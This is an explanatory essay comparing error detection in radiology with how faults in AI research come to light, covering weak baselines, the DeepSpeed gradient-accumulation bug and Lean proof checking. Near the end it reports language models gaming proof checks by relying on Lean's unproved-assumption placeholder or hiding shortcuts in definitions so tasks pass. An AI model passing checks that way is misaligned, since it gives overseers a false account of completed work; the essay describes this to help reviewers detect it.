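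Doctors find these errors because the benign biopsy result seems implausible given the scan. If a wrong benign result seems plausible, they usually don't repeat the biopsy, so the error isn't counted unless the cancer is found later. Biopsies, like scans, are therefore only partially verified, and the true error rate of tissue diagnosis is probably somewhat higher than these studies suggest.

Pathologists also have to interpret what they see. Some breast lesions lie on the border between an overgrowth of abnormal cells and an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and two competent pathologists can classify the same slide differently. Depending on which pathologist reads the slide, the radiologist who recalled the patient is credited with finding a cancer or with raising a false alarm. For a radiologist who finds eight cancers a year, one such slide changes the detection rate by an eighth.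 Pathologists disagree far less about obvious invasive cancers, so the feedback is least reliable for the cases where the radiologist also had most reason to be unsure.

A tissue diagnosis is also a weaker check on a radiologist's reading if the pathologist's judgment isn't independent. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance could lead pathologists into clinically important errors, and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable. If a radiologist and a pathologist both rely on AI tools, each may accept a machine's mistake, so their agreement will be weaker evidence than when both worked unaided.

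Overdiagnosis is a different problem, because the pathologist's diagnosis is correct but doesn't show whether finding the cancer helped the patient. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The biopsy shows cancer, the radiologist gets credit for finding it, and the patient has treatment that does no good. Doctors usually cannot tell which patients these are, because they treat nearly everyone they diagnose and never see what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can only estimate how many there are by comparing large groups of people who did and didn't have screening. A radiologist who is especially good at spotting harmless cancers will have an excellent detection rate, and no individual result will reveal the problem.

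### Late answers and lenient colleagues

A benign diagnosis can take even longer to establish than a malignant one. He, Li and colleagues (*Tool and Trainer?*, 2025) needed lung scans with known diagnoses for an experiment at a Chinese hospital. They accepted a nodule as malignant if a pathologist had confirmed it after surgery, but as benign only if it had not changed significantly in three years.

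In breast screening, audits can add years to the wait for interval-cancer data. In the Netherlands, a national centre audits each group of screening radiologists about every three years, using four years of results. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* (Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues, 2025) lists an audit from April 2017 that covered 2012 to 2015. By then the oldest readings were more than five years old, and some radiologists had presumably changed how they worked. Interval-cancer data were still incomplete, and Geertse and colleagues could not compare each group's audit results with its sensitivity.

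Peer review is much faster, but it finds few errors. At the Canadian practice that O'Keeffe and colleagues studied, reviewers found a clinically significant discrepancy in 0.6% of the reports they checked. O'Keeffe and colleagues also cite disagreement rates that are sometimes 30% or more in blinded research, where radiologists read the same images without knowing what the others concluded.

Much of this gap could exist even if every reviewer were strict. Suppose two radiologists disagree on 20% of abnormal scans and never on normal ones. In a research collection where half of the scans are abnormal, they will disagree on 10% of all scans. In a clinic where 5% are abnormal, they will disagree on 1%. Researchers also ask readers to look for a long list of findings and record each one, whereas an ordinary report mentions only what seems relevant, which leaves less to disagree about.

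Other causes reflect worse on peer review. A reviewer can see the original report, which may influence what they notice, and some radiologists are reluctant to criticise a colleague. Radiologists also disagree about what counts as an error. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study in which several specialists reassessed 25 cases that a reviewer had scored as significant errors. The specialists' agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.11 to 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement that low, the original radiologist could reasonably have blamed a bad score on the reviewer.

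Hospitals find more discrepancies when a senior radiologist rechecks every report. Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, examined 1,250 CT scans from an Indian teaching hospital, where trainees on call wrote a first report and a consultant issued the final one within 24 hours. The two reports differed in 14% of cases, and in 6% the difference was clinically significant, ten times the rate in the Canadian study. The comparison exaggerates the effect of rechecking, because trainees make more mistakes than qualified radiologists and the Canadian study did not include CT. Vijayakumar and colleagues also assumed the consultant's report was correct, without a blinded rereading, so they would have missed any error the consultant shared. But the trainees got feedback on every case from someone more experienced within a day, which very few qualified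 radiologists can expect.

### Does outcome feedback make radiologists more accurate?

There is little direct evidence on whether radiologists read better when they learn what happened to their patients. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), Molins, Macià and colleagues gave the same 200 mammograms to radiologists across Spain. Thirty came from women with cancer confirmed by pathologists, and 170 from women who were still free of it two years later. The researchers also interviewed the 21 participants who read mammograms routinely. They classed a radiologist as receiving feedback if the radiologist's team had a protocol for following up every woman it referred for more tests.

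After adjusting for age, reading volume and other aspects of experience, Molins and colleagues found that the odds of a radiologist correctly passing a cancer-free mammogram were 37% higher with feedback (odds ratio for specificity, 1.37). For a radiologist with a specificity of 64%, that would mean a rise to about 71%. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.98, so there was no sign that radiologists with feedback caught more cancers.

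One would expect this from partial verification. The teams followed up the women they had referred for tests, so the radiologists learned which of their suspicions were false alarms but heard little about the cancers they had missed. Such feedback could teach them to raise fewer false alarms, but hardly any of it could help them miss fewer cancers.

The study is too weak to support much of an argument, and "no gain" here means only that the researchers could not detect one. Eighteen of the 21 radiologists received feedback, so the comparison rests on the three who did not. Before adjustment, the two groups had specificities of 66% and 64%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The estimate for sensitivity was so imprecise that feedback might have halved the odds of catching a cancer or doubled them.

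Even a large and precise difference would not have shown that feedback was the cause. Teams that follow up their patients may also have better equipment, more supervision or more conscientious staff. Good radiologists may prefer to work in such teams, or may have set up the protocol themselves. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations, because nobody knows how well the radiologists read before they started getting feedback.

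Geertse and colleagues could at least compare performance before and after feedback. They studied 12 groups of Dutch radiologists who read 6.8 million screening examinations between 2010 and 2019. Auditors made 37 recommendations, all about the recall rate, and the researchers could follow up 24 of them. The rate moved in the recommended direction in 17 of those 24 cases, and in 11 of the 17 the group met the national target after a year.

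In 2015 auditors advised one group to recall fewer women, because it had recalled 11.1% of those attending for the first time and few of the women it recalled had cancer. By 2016 that rate had fallen by 4.7 percentage points. In 2017 they advised another group to recall more women, because its recall rate was so low that it might have been missing cancers. The rate rose, and by 2019 the group was also detecting more cancers.

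Geertse and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the audits caused the changes. One alternative explanation is regression to the mean. Auditors comment when a group's recall rate is unusually high or low, and an unusual rate is likely to move closer to the average even without feedback. The targets also changed during the study. The upper limit for first-time screening rose from 3.5% to 5% in July 2016, so one group whose rate fell from 7.2% to 4.9% met the new target but would have missed the old one.

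Recall rate is also a poor measure of accuracy. A group can recall fewer women by getting better at recognising harmless shadows, or by becoming less cautious, in which case it will miss more cancers. To tell the difference, the auditors would have needed the missing interval-cancer data. Geertse and colleagues suspect the audits would work better if they were more frequent, gave each radiologist individual results and explained how to reach the target.

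A randomised trial could separate the effect of feedback from other influences on radiologists' performance. Researchers would assign some practising radiologists to receive their patients' outcomes and others to carry on as usual, then test both groups on new scans. Such trials seem to be rare or nonexistent, even though researchers have run many trials of audit and feedback in other parts of medicine. One reason may be that a trial would need many cancers per radiologist to detect a modest change in sensitivity, and in ordinary screening those take years to accumulate.

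The experiments by He and colleagues were randomised, but they tested instead whether training with an AI system's output helps people learn to read scans. In the first, 336 medical trainees with little experience of radiology attended a workshop on ten lung scans. For half of them, the material included the AI's outline of each nodule, its measurements and its estimate of the chance of cancer. Some trainees from each half then judged 30 new scans without any help. Those who had trained with the AI were right 71.0% of the time, against 67.8% for the others. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was also smaller, at about 10 percentage points instead of 14.

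The trainees therefore learned something lasting from an imperfect AI, which classified 25 of the 30 test scans correctly. But the experiment compared trainees who saw the AI's annotations with trainees who did not, so it did not test the effect of learning true outcomes. The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. Sensitivity was about 4 percentage points lower in the group that had trained with AI, although that difference could have been due to chance. It is unknown whether experienced radiologists would benefit in the same way, since they have much less to learn from ten annotated scans.

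### Feedback for radiologists who check an AI's findings

A radiologist who works with AI needs to know whether the final reading was right and whether they were right to follow or overrule the AI. Hospitals are only beginning to collect the second kind of information. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States who had experience of AI or an interest in it. The most common way to monitor a tool was to compare its output afterwards with the radiologist's report, which served as the ground truth.

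This method can show how often a radiologist overruled the AI, but not whether the radiologist was right to do so. As in peer review, it counts an error shared by the radiologist and the AI as agreement, even though radiologists have the most to learn from such errors.

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study from November 2026, radiologists called a way to flag AI errors a "must-have". They mainly wanted to flag recurring false alarms, such as when a tool mistakes a nipple shadow or a heart-monitor lead for disease. These flags could help a developer improve the product, but they would teach radiologists less, because radiologists can flag only the errors they have already recognised.

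Errors that a radiologist does not recognise can do serious damage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An ordinary tool should be wrong less often than this one, but that would give radiologists fewer chances to learn to doubt it.

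AI can also change how sure a radiologist feels without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings and their classification in only 9.7%, and confidence rose much more often than it fell. The study had no comparison group that reread the images without AI, so some of the increase may have come from looking twice. Without outcome feedback, a trainee cannot know whether the extra confidence is deserved.

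Better-calibrated radiologists, whose confidence more closely matches their accuracy, seem to make better use of AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed data on 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. On average, the AI raised their accuracy by 0.52 percentage points, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among radiologists who were equally accurate on their own, an improvement in calibration of one standard deviation went with an extra gain of 0.49 points, nearly as large as the average gain.

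Martin presents this as an association, and it became slightly weaker statistically when the analysis weighted each radiologist equally. Well-calibrated radiologists may know when they need help, or they may be more careful people. The study also measured accuracy against the average opinion of five expert radiologists, so a radiologist who read an X-ray correctly was scored as less accurate if the experts were wrong about it. Martin did not test whether feedback would make a poorly calibrated radiologist better at using AI.

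The clearest evidence on that question comes from people who are not radiologists. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI chatbot. The researchers instructed some chatbots to always argue for the correct answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. Some participants saw the right answer after each conversation, while others never did.

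Participants who saw the right answers came to follow the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without the answers, participants followed the always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time. People tended to start with high trust in the AI and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Talking to the chatbot gave them plenty of reasoning to examine, but this didn't make up for not seeing the answers.

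The conditions for learning in that experiment were nearly ideal. The answers were immediate and certainly correct, and the bad chatbot was wrong every time, so a few rounds were enough. If a radiologist's AI tool were wrong in 5% of cases, five checked cases would contain no AI error 77% of the time, and the radiologist would have to check 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For scans that both the tool and the radiologist called normal, checking 59 would mean investigating 59 patients whom nobody suspects of being ill.

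## How errors in AI research come to light, and after how long

Machine-learning research has no registry of results that later proved wrong, whereas a breast-screening service can search a cancer registry for tumours that its readers missed. A computer can fully check some results, such as formal mathematical proofs, but an error in an ordinary experiment comes to light only if somebody repeats the work, compares other work with it, builds on it or puts it into use. Most people who do these things are not looking for mistakes.

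The cases below come from research by people. AI agents use the same software libraries, benchmarks and published scores, so the same faults can affect their work.

### Rerunning or rewriting the code

The most direct check is to rerun the original code on the original data and see whether the same numbers come out. Authors have a reason to do this before they publish, and so does anyone who wants to extend the work. A rerun can expose missing files, results that depend on a lucky random seed, and numbers copied wrongly into the paper. It misses faults in the code, because faulty code will produce the same wrong answer again.

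A failed rerun doesn't prove that a finding is false. In September 2024 the journal Science published an experiment in which conversations with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal later issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers. The researchers had learned that problems in their public dataset made some of the published values hard to reproduce. They then found that their analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described.

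Their reanalysis, which Science was still evaluating, gave results of similar size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments. On this evidence, a reviewer who had approved the study would have been right about its conclusion despite being wrong about some details.

Rewriting the code from the paper's description can expose bugs that rerunning the original code would repeat, as well as important details that the paper left out. Doctoral students do this to learn a method, rival groups to compare it with their own, and engineers to move it into different software. It takes much more work than a rerun, and if the new version scores lower, either team may have made the mistake.

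An exact replication repeats any mistake in the experiment's design. Several well-known papers predicted that AI models would deteriorate quickly as they trained on text and images made by earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how machine learning corrects itself, point out that the experiments behind these predictions trained each new model only on the previous model's output. When other researchers mixed in real data, as a developer normally would, the models deteriorated little or not at all. Repeating the original experiments exactly would have confirmed their results.

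### Checking what the new method was compared with

Most machine-learning papers claim that a new method beats a baseline, which may be an older method or the same model before training. The claim can be wrong even if the new method works as described, because the baseline may have scored lower than it should. Researchers have little reason to put as much work into the baseline as into their own method. The people most likely to check a baseline are those who developed it, critics of the new claim, and people choosing between the two methods.

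In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a language model attempts problems and the software reinforces attempts that earn a reward. Some of the papers reported surprising success with a single training example or with random rewards. Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the model developer's figures or with standardised evaluations. Most of the papers' scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when evaluated correctly.

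Small choices in testing can produce such a gap. The model may write its answer in a format that the marking program cannot read, or run out of space before it finishes. Training can then raise the score by teaching the model the right format, without making it better at mathematics.

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that random rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. The paper gave the untrained model's score as about 49%, but other groups had measured about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain is six or seven points.

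That calculation may be unfair to the paper, because a better evaluation might also have raised the trained model's score. Comparing published figures cannot settle this. Both models have to be tested in the same way, which is why Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and individual answers. Their comparison shows that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, but it does not show that the claims were false.

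The check was quick because it required no new training. The papers were still new, and trustworthy scores for the untrained models were already available. If a baseline is a trained model, as an older method usually is, there may be no trustworthy score to compare it with, in which case somebody has to train it again.

### Using a result

Anyone who builds on a result tests it to some extent, and will probably notice if it fails badly. They are less likely to notice an error that leaves the result useful. In 2020 an OpenAI paper, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, gave a formula for a common technique in which a model writes n answers and a scoring system picks the best. The formula is supposed to measure how far this selection moves the output from what the model would normally write:

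shift = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The formula cannot always be right. If a model gives the same answer every time, picking the best of four changes nothing, so the shift is zero, but the formula gives about 0.64. Other researchers used it in well-known studies before papers published from 2024 onwards showed that it gives only an upper limit, often a loose one. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no attempt to recheck the earlier studies with the correct calculation.

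Deployment exposes errors that appear only under real conditions, such as when users ask questions unlike those in the benchmark. A company has reason to investigate when its product fails, and customers may complain before the staff notice a problem. But the cause could be the original research, the company's own code or a change in what users want, and engineers can often fix the product without finding out which.

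Some errors would cause no visible failure. In 2022 ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave an Outstanding Paper award to a paper on a method that was supposed to train models without exposing private data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied the same year that, in statistical tests, the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative. A hospital that used it could have put patients' records at risk without noticing, because a model that leaks data can still give good answers. Similarly, a company that adopts a method because it beat a weak baseline gets a working model and does not see the better one it could have had.

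### The fault in DeepSpeed

Researchers often teach a language model to reason by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. In 2025 several groups proposed methods that mixed the two and reported that these beat the standard sequence. In April 2026 Limozin, Durech and colleagues showed in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that software faults and poor training settings had weakened the fine-tuned models in the comparison. Limozin did the work for a master's thesis.

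The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a software library for training large models. During training, the software computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce its errors. It normally combines the gradients from a whole batch of examples before it changes the weights. If the batch does not fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), the software splits it into micro-batches, processes them in turn and adds up their gradients. DeepSpeed can save more GPU memory by moving the optimizer, which updates the weights, to the computer's main processor, but the gradients then have to be copied there.

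In September 2024 a change to DeepSpeed put the copying instruction in a branch of the code that ran only for the first micro-batch. The GPUs still added up the later gradients correctly, but the optimizer never received them. The change was meant to fix an earlier mistake in how the library added up gradients, which the accompanying note, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, attributes partly to a counter that started at the wrong number.

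Suppose a batch has four micro-batches whose gradients call for changes of +4, −2, −3 and −3 to one weight. The average is −1, so the optimizer should lower the weight. With the fault, it receives only the +4, divides by four as usual, and raises the weight by 1. Training doesn't crash or produce an error message, and because the first micro-batch's gradient will point in roughly the right direction in many updates, the model still learns, but less well.

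*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, one of the mixed methods. The public instructions for training its fine-tuned baseline, reproduced on the ecosyste.ms software index page *LUFFY*, specify batches of 64 examples, eight GPUs and micro-batches of one example. Each GPU therefore processed eight micro-batches per update, and seven of them had no effect.

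The smaller fault was in OpenRLHF, a training framework that uses DeepSpeed. It averaged the model's error within each part of a batch and then averaged those results, when it should have averaged over all the tokens, or pieces of words, in the batch. If one part has 100 tokens with an average error of 1 and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 2, the correct figure is 1.9, but OpenRLHF would calculate 1.5. Short solutions therefore had too much influence on training.

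The DeepSpeed fault affected only the baselines. These included the standard two-stage method, whose reinforcement learning started from a badly fine-tuned model. The researchers had built their new methods in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, but had trained the fine-tuned models for comparison in OpenRLHF or a similar framework. A fault that affected the new methods and the baselines equally might have lowered all the scores without changing which method scored highest.

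The weak baselines then spread in different ways. The Prefix-RFT paper took its baseline scores from the LUFFY paper. The ReLIFT team used Llama-Factory, another framework susceptible to the fault, but had not released its exact settings. The HPT paper said only that it followed earlier work as closely as possible. Limozin and colleagues assume that both ReLIFT and HPT inherited the problem, which is likely but not proven. The baseline for a fifth method, SRFT, was weak for an unrelated reason: its learning rate was ten times lower than the others used. A reader who saw similar baselines in all five papers might have taken them for independent measurements.

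Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of each fault by fine-tuning the same model in OpenRLHF with and without each repair, and again in verl. They tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark, and averaged the scores over three training runs.

| Fine-tuning setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 |
| Averaging fault fixed | 49.1 |
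| DeepSpeed fault fixed | 53.4 |
| Both faults fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Two separately written frameworks gave matching results once the faults were removed. The gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size, also helped locate the cause. It was much too small in the faulty version but matched verl's when the optimizer stayed on the GPUs, so the problem had to be in the code that moved the optimizer off them.

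The standard method with reinforcement learning added averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, 3.8 points above SRFT, the best of the five published alternatives. On a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, it led by 22.2 points. A shortened version with a tenth of the reinforcement learning still beat all five methods on the mathematics benchmarks and needed less computation than either LUFFY or ReLIFT.

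Limozin and colleagues disproved the published comparisons, but some of the comparison remains uncertain, and the methods could still be useful. SRFT scored higher on tests outside mathematics, with 62.5 against 59.9. When they trained LUFFY themselves, it scored 46.3 instead of the published 50.1, and one run is not enough to explain the difference. They also accept that mixed training might help if it started from a properly fine-tuned model.

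### What a careful reviewer could have noticed

Suppose that agents had run the LUFFY experiments in 2025 and a reviewer had to decide whether to sign off. The results table showed averages of 44.1 for fine-tuning alone, 48.2 for the standard two-stage method and 50.1 for LUFFY, an order that would not have looked suspicious. Yan and colleagues had also tested whether LUFFY's lead was statistically significant, but that test only checks whether chance could explain the difference, so it would not have revealed a broken baseline. Rerunning the code would not have revealed it either, because the same fault would have produced much the same low scores.

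The best clue was in the documentation for OpenR1-Qwen-7B, a public model from the AI company Hugging Face. Yan and colleagues wrote that their fine-tuning followed the settings for that model. The reviewer could have compared the two models' percentage scores on MATH-500 and on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The public model's scores come from Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Qwen-7B*.

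| Benchmark | LUFFY paper's fine-tuned baseline | OpenR1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.2 | 47.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3 | 33.2 |

The gap was large enough to question, but there were possible innocent explanations. Hugging Face had started from a model that already followed instructions, trained it on more examples and allowed longer solutions. The AIME scores were also unstable. An earlier version of Hugging Face's page gave 36.7 for 2024 and 40.0 for 2025, with the same MATH-500 score. These explanations proved insufficient only later, when Limozin and colleagues used the LUFFY team's own training examples and starting model and reached 90.0 on MATH-500.

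Yan and colleagues also reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the instructions they gave their other models, so they simplified its prompt. Limozin and colleagues found that Llama followed the full instructions without difficulty after proper fine-tuning. A reviewer could easily have missed the significance of the reported failure, since small models often fail to follow instructions.

A short experiment would have been more informative than any of these clues. Moving the optimizer to a different processor should not change what the model learns, so the reviewer could have run a few updates with the optimizer on the GPUs and compared the gradient norms. But the reviewer would first have needed a reason to suspect that setting. The paper named verl as its training software, and the DeepSpeed command was in the project's public code.

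Someone commenting on the original change had already pointed out the fault, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the note that accompanied the eventual repair. But few reviewers of a paper on mathematical reasoning would read the discussion of an old change to a software library.

A conscientious reviewer could therefore have approved the LUFFY comparison. Hindsight makes it easy to overstate how visible the problem was, as with a missed cancer on an old mammogram. It would have been reasonable to expect a reviewer to ask about the gap with OpenR1-Qwen-7B and to be less confident in the comparison until someone explained it.

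### How long errors last

The DeepSpeed fault existed for about 19 months before Limozin and colleagues reported it. The detection delay, which runs from the acceptance of a faulty result to the discovery of the fault, was shorter. It was about a year for readers who relied on the LUFFY paper when it first appeared in April 2025, and about four months for those who trusted it only after Yan and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025.

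Other delays have been much longer. Schaeffer and colleagues list disputed or mistaken claims, including the following:

| Claim | Published | Challenged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method protects private data | 2022 | 2022 | Under a year |
| The best-of-n formula is exact | 2020 | 2024 | About 4 years |
| Networks that learn to navigate develop brain-like patterns on their own | 2018 | 2022 | About 4 years |
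| New deep reinforcement-learning methods improve on older ones | Various years | 2021 | Up to 6 years |

In the navigation case, Schaeffer and other critics argued that the researchers had built the patterns into the networks through subtle design choices. The re-examination in the last row covered more than 16 prominent publications and found that many of the algorithms were not the improvements they had seemed to be.

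The average of these delays would be a poor guide to how long a typical error takes to come to light, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose the cases to show that the field needs a better way to correct itself. Retraction dates are more systematic, but they mark when a journal acted, which is after it learned of the problem and investigated it. In the chatbot case, Science published its warning about a month after the researchers reported the problem, before it had finished evaluating their new analysis.

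An average delay based on corrected papers also leaves out the errors that nobody has found. Suppose 100 papers each contain a serious fault, and other researchers discover 20 of the faults after one year and 10 after four years. The average delay for those 30 is two years. The other 70 papers are still wrong, but they don't affect the average because they have no date of discovery. If researchers stopped looking for the faults that take longer to find, the reported delay would fall to one year, and the field would appear to be correcting itself faster.

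### Why corrections miss the people who approved the work

Fixing a fault does not identify the earlier results it affected. DeepSpeed's developers listed their repair as one of 28 changes in the release notes for version 0.19.0. They described it as a fix to the "gradient norm" and did not warn that models trained with earlier versions might be worse than they should be. A researcher who read the notes could have thought the library had only been reporting a statistic incorrectly.

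The same release fixed two related faults. In certain setups that calculated gradients several times before each update, the library had kept only the last result, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*. The other fault left some gradients out of the average across GPUs. In its note, DeepSpeed says users would see training curves diverge between setups that should have been equivalent.

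Even a well-publicised fault can remain in software for more than a year. Limozin and colleagues note that two blog posts described the averaging problem in October 2024. The developers of verl fixed it 13 months later, in November 2025. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it when Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper.

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most prominent work at conferences, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the largest conferences have no proper way to deal with a paper that turns out to be wrong. These conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove the paper and no procedure for attaching a correction, and they cannot make the authors withdraw it. A journal such as Science can at least put a warning on a flawed paper.

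Critics therefore publish wherever they can, and readers of the original may never see what they write. One researcher found that a new optimizer had beaten only a badly tuned version of its standard competitor, but reported this only on Twitter, believing the field would not value a paper about it. A critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) received 2% as many citations as the original. A 2014 paper on a method called Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the results were not reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments on several websites.

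Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the big conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish peer-reviewed challenges to earlier work, including their own. The original authors could take part in the review. The track would accept challenges to misleading interpretations as well as to results that cannot be reproduced. Critics would get a publication that counts towards their careers, and they would have more time than ordinary peer reviewers, who must judge a paper within a few weeks at conferences as large as NeurIPS, which received over 27,000 submissions in 2025.

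The track's proponents say that their case rests partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and several of them wrote critiques that the paper uses as examples. The incentive fits the problem, because finding a weak baseline can take months and currently earns little credit. But critics would naturally choose famous papers, so errors in obscure ones would remain hidden, and some corrections would have to wait for the next conference. A published refutation also reaches only the people who read it, so the peer reviewer who recommended the original paper, or the engineer who adopted its method, might never learn that they were wrong.

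A laboratory that runs its own experiments is in a better position, because it can record who approved each result and which software and settings were used. When the DeepSpeed fix came out, such a laboratory could have searched its records for experiments that used an affected version with the optimizer moved off the GPUs, and told each reviewer which of their approved results needed rechecking.

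## Which automated results can be checked at once

The DeepSpeed fault lasted about 19 months, although anyone who suspected it could have confirmed it with a short experiment. Other errors in AI research can also be tested in minutes or hours, and most of the delay in finding them comes from nobody running the test. A radiologist who doubts a normal-looking scan often has no such test and must wait for the patient to come back.

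### Why an experiment can be easier to check than a scan

Radiologists cannot order biopsies for everyone whose scan looked normal, because most of those patients are healthy and a biopsy could harm them. This risk is one of the main reasons that verification in radiology is partial. Rerunning an AI experiment puts no one at risk, and the only obstacle left is the cost, so a laboratory can test even the results that its reviewers rejected.

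A researcher can train the same model twice, with and without a new method, and see what difference the method makes, whereas a doctor cannot find out how a treated patient would have done without treatment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers AI safety unusually well suited to such experiments, because researchers can study both a model's behaviour and its inner workings, and can test ideas at computer speed instead of waiting for slower physical processes. These experiments often need less computing power than research on making models more capable, though Carlsmith warns that this could change if safety researchers had to experiment with the most expensive stage of training.

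How soon a result can be checked depends on its type. A computer can check a proof as soon as someone has written it in the right form. Repeating a benchmark test on a small model may take an hour. A claim that a safety method will work on a more powerful model may be impossible to test until somebody builds that model, and by then people may already be relying on the claim.

### What a proof checker guarantees

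Mathematicians often rely on a result because they know its author or trust the journal that published it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can verify everything that new work depends on.

A proof assistant is software that checks mathematical proofs, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote them. In Lean, the author writes the proof as code, and the computer checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. The part that does the checking, called the kernel, is small enough for people to audit. Anyone can also export a proof and check it independently, according to *Lean*, a talk by the software's chief architect (de Moura, 2026). If a proof passes and uses no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if the checker is wrong, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

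Human readers are less dependable. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) recall in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that referees worked for years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but could not certify it, and a machine eventually did. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a theorem in quantum information, appeared in 2010 and came into wide use before anyone found a gap in its proof 13 years later. Lean has since checked a new proof.

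Checking can also be fast. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

Lean checks a statement written in code, but not whether that statement matches the claim in the paper. Suppose an agent reports a theorem about every training method that is both fast and private, but defines the two terms so that no method can be both. Lean will accept the theorem because no method could contradict it, but the theorem is useless because it applies to no method. Similarly, in a project on the theory of gases, Lean accepted a statement that referred to a class of functions that turned out to contain only the zero function. A human reviewer caught the problem.

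Models also take shortcuts. Lean has a placeholder that tells it to assume a result without proof, and in one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs for relying on it. A reviewer can catch this immediately because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. The list does not show shortcuts hidden in definitions, which allowed 34 of 71 Lean tasks to pass in another project.

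Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. This is much less work than checking a proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter, but it takes judgment and the reviewer can get it wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet made this comparison when they released their agents' Lean proofs.

To check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, someone has to read every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after publication.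 A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.

A detection delay of one day is short, but it applies only to that error. The three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts (0.4%) give only a minimum for the share that are faulty, because one day is not long enough to read the rest. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that checking a paper-length result for correctness, novelty and usefulness takes three working days, which they consider short. At that pace, one person would need more than eight years to check all 722.

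### Results graded by a score

Most experiments on AI models produce measurements, which a proof assistant cannot check. Measurements are easiest to verify when researchers choose the metric in advance and a separate computer calculates the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes agents working on a problem of this type. They had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

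The score was the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

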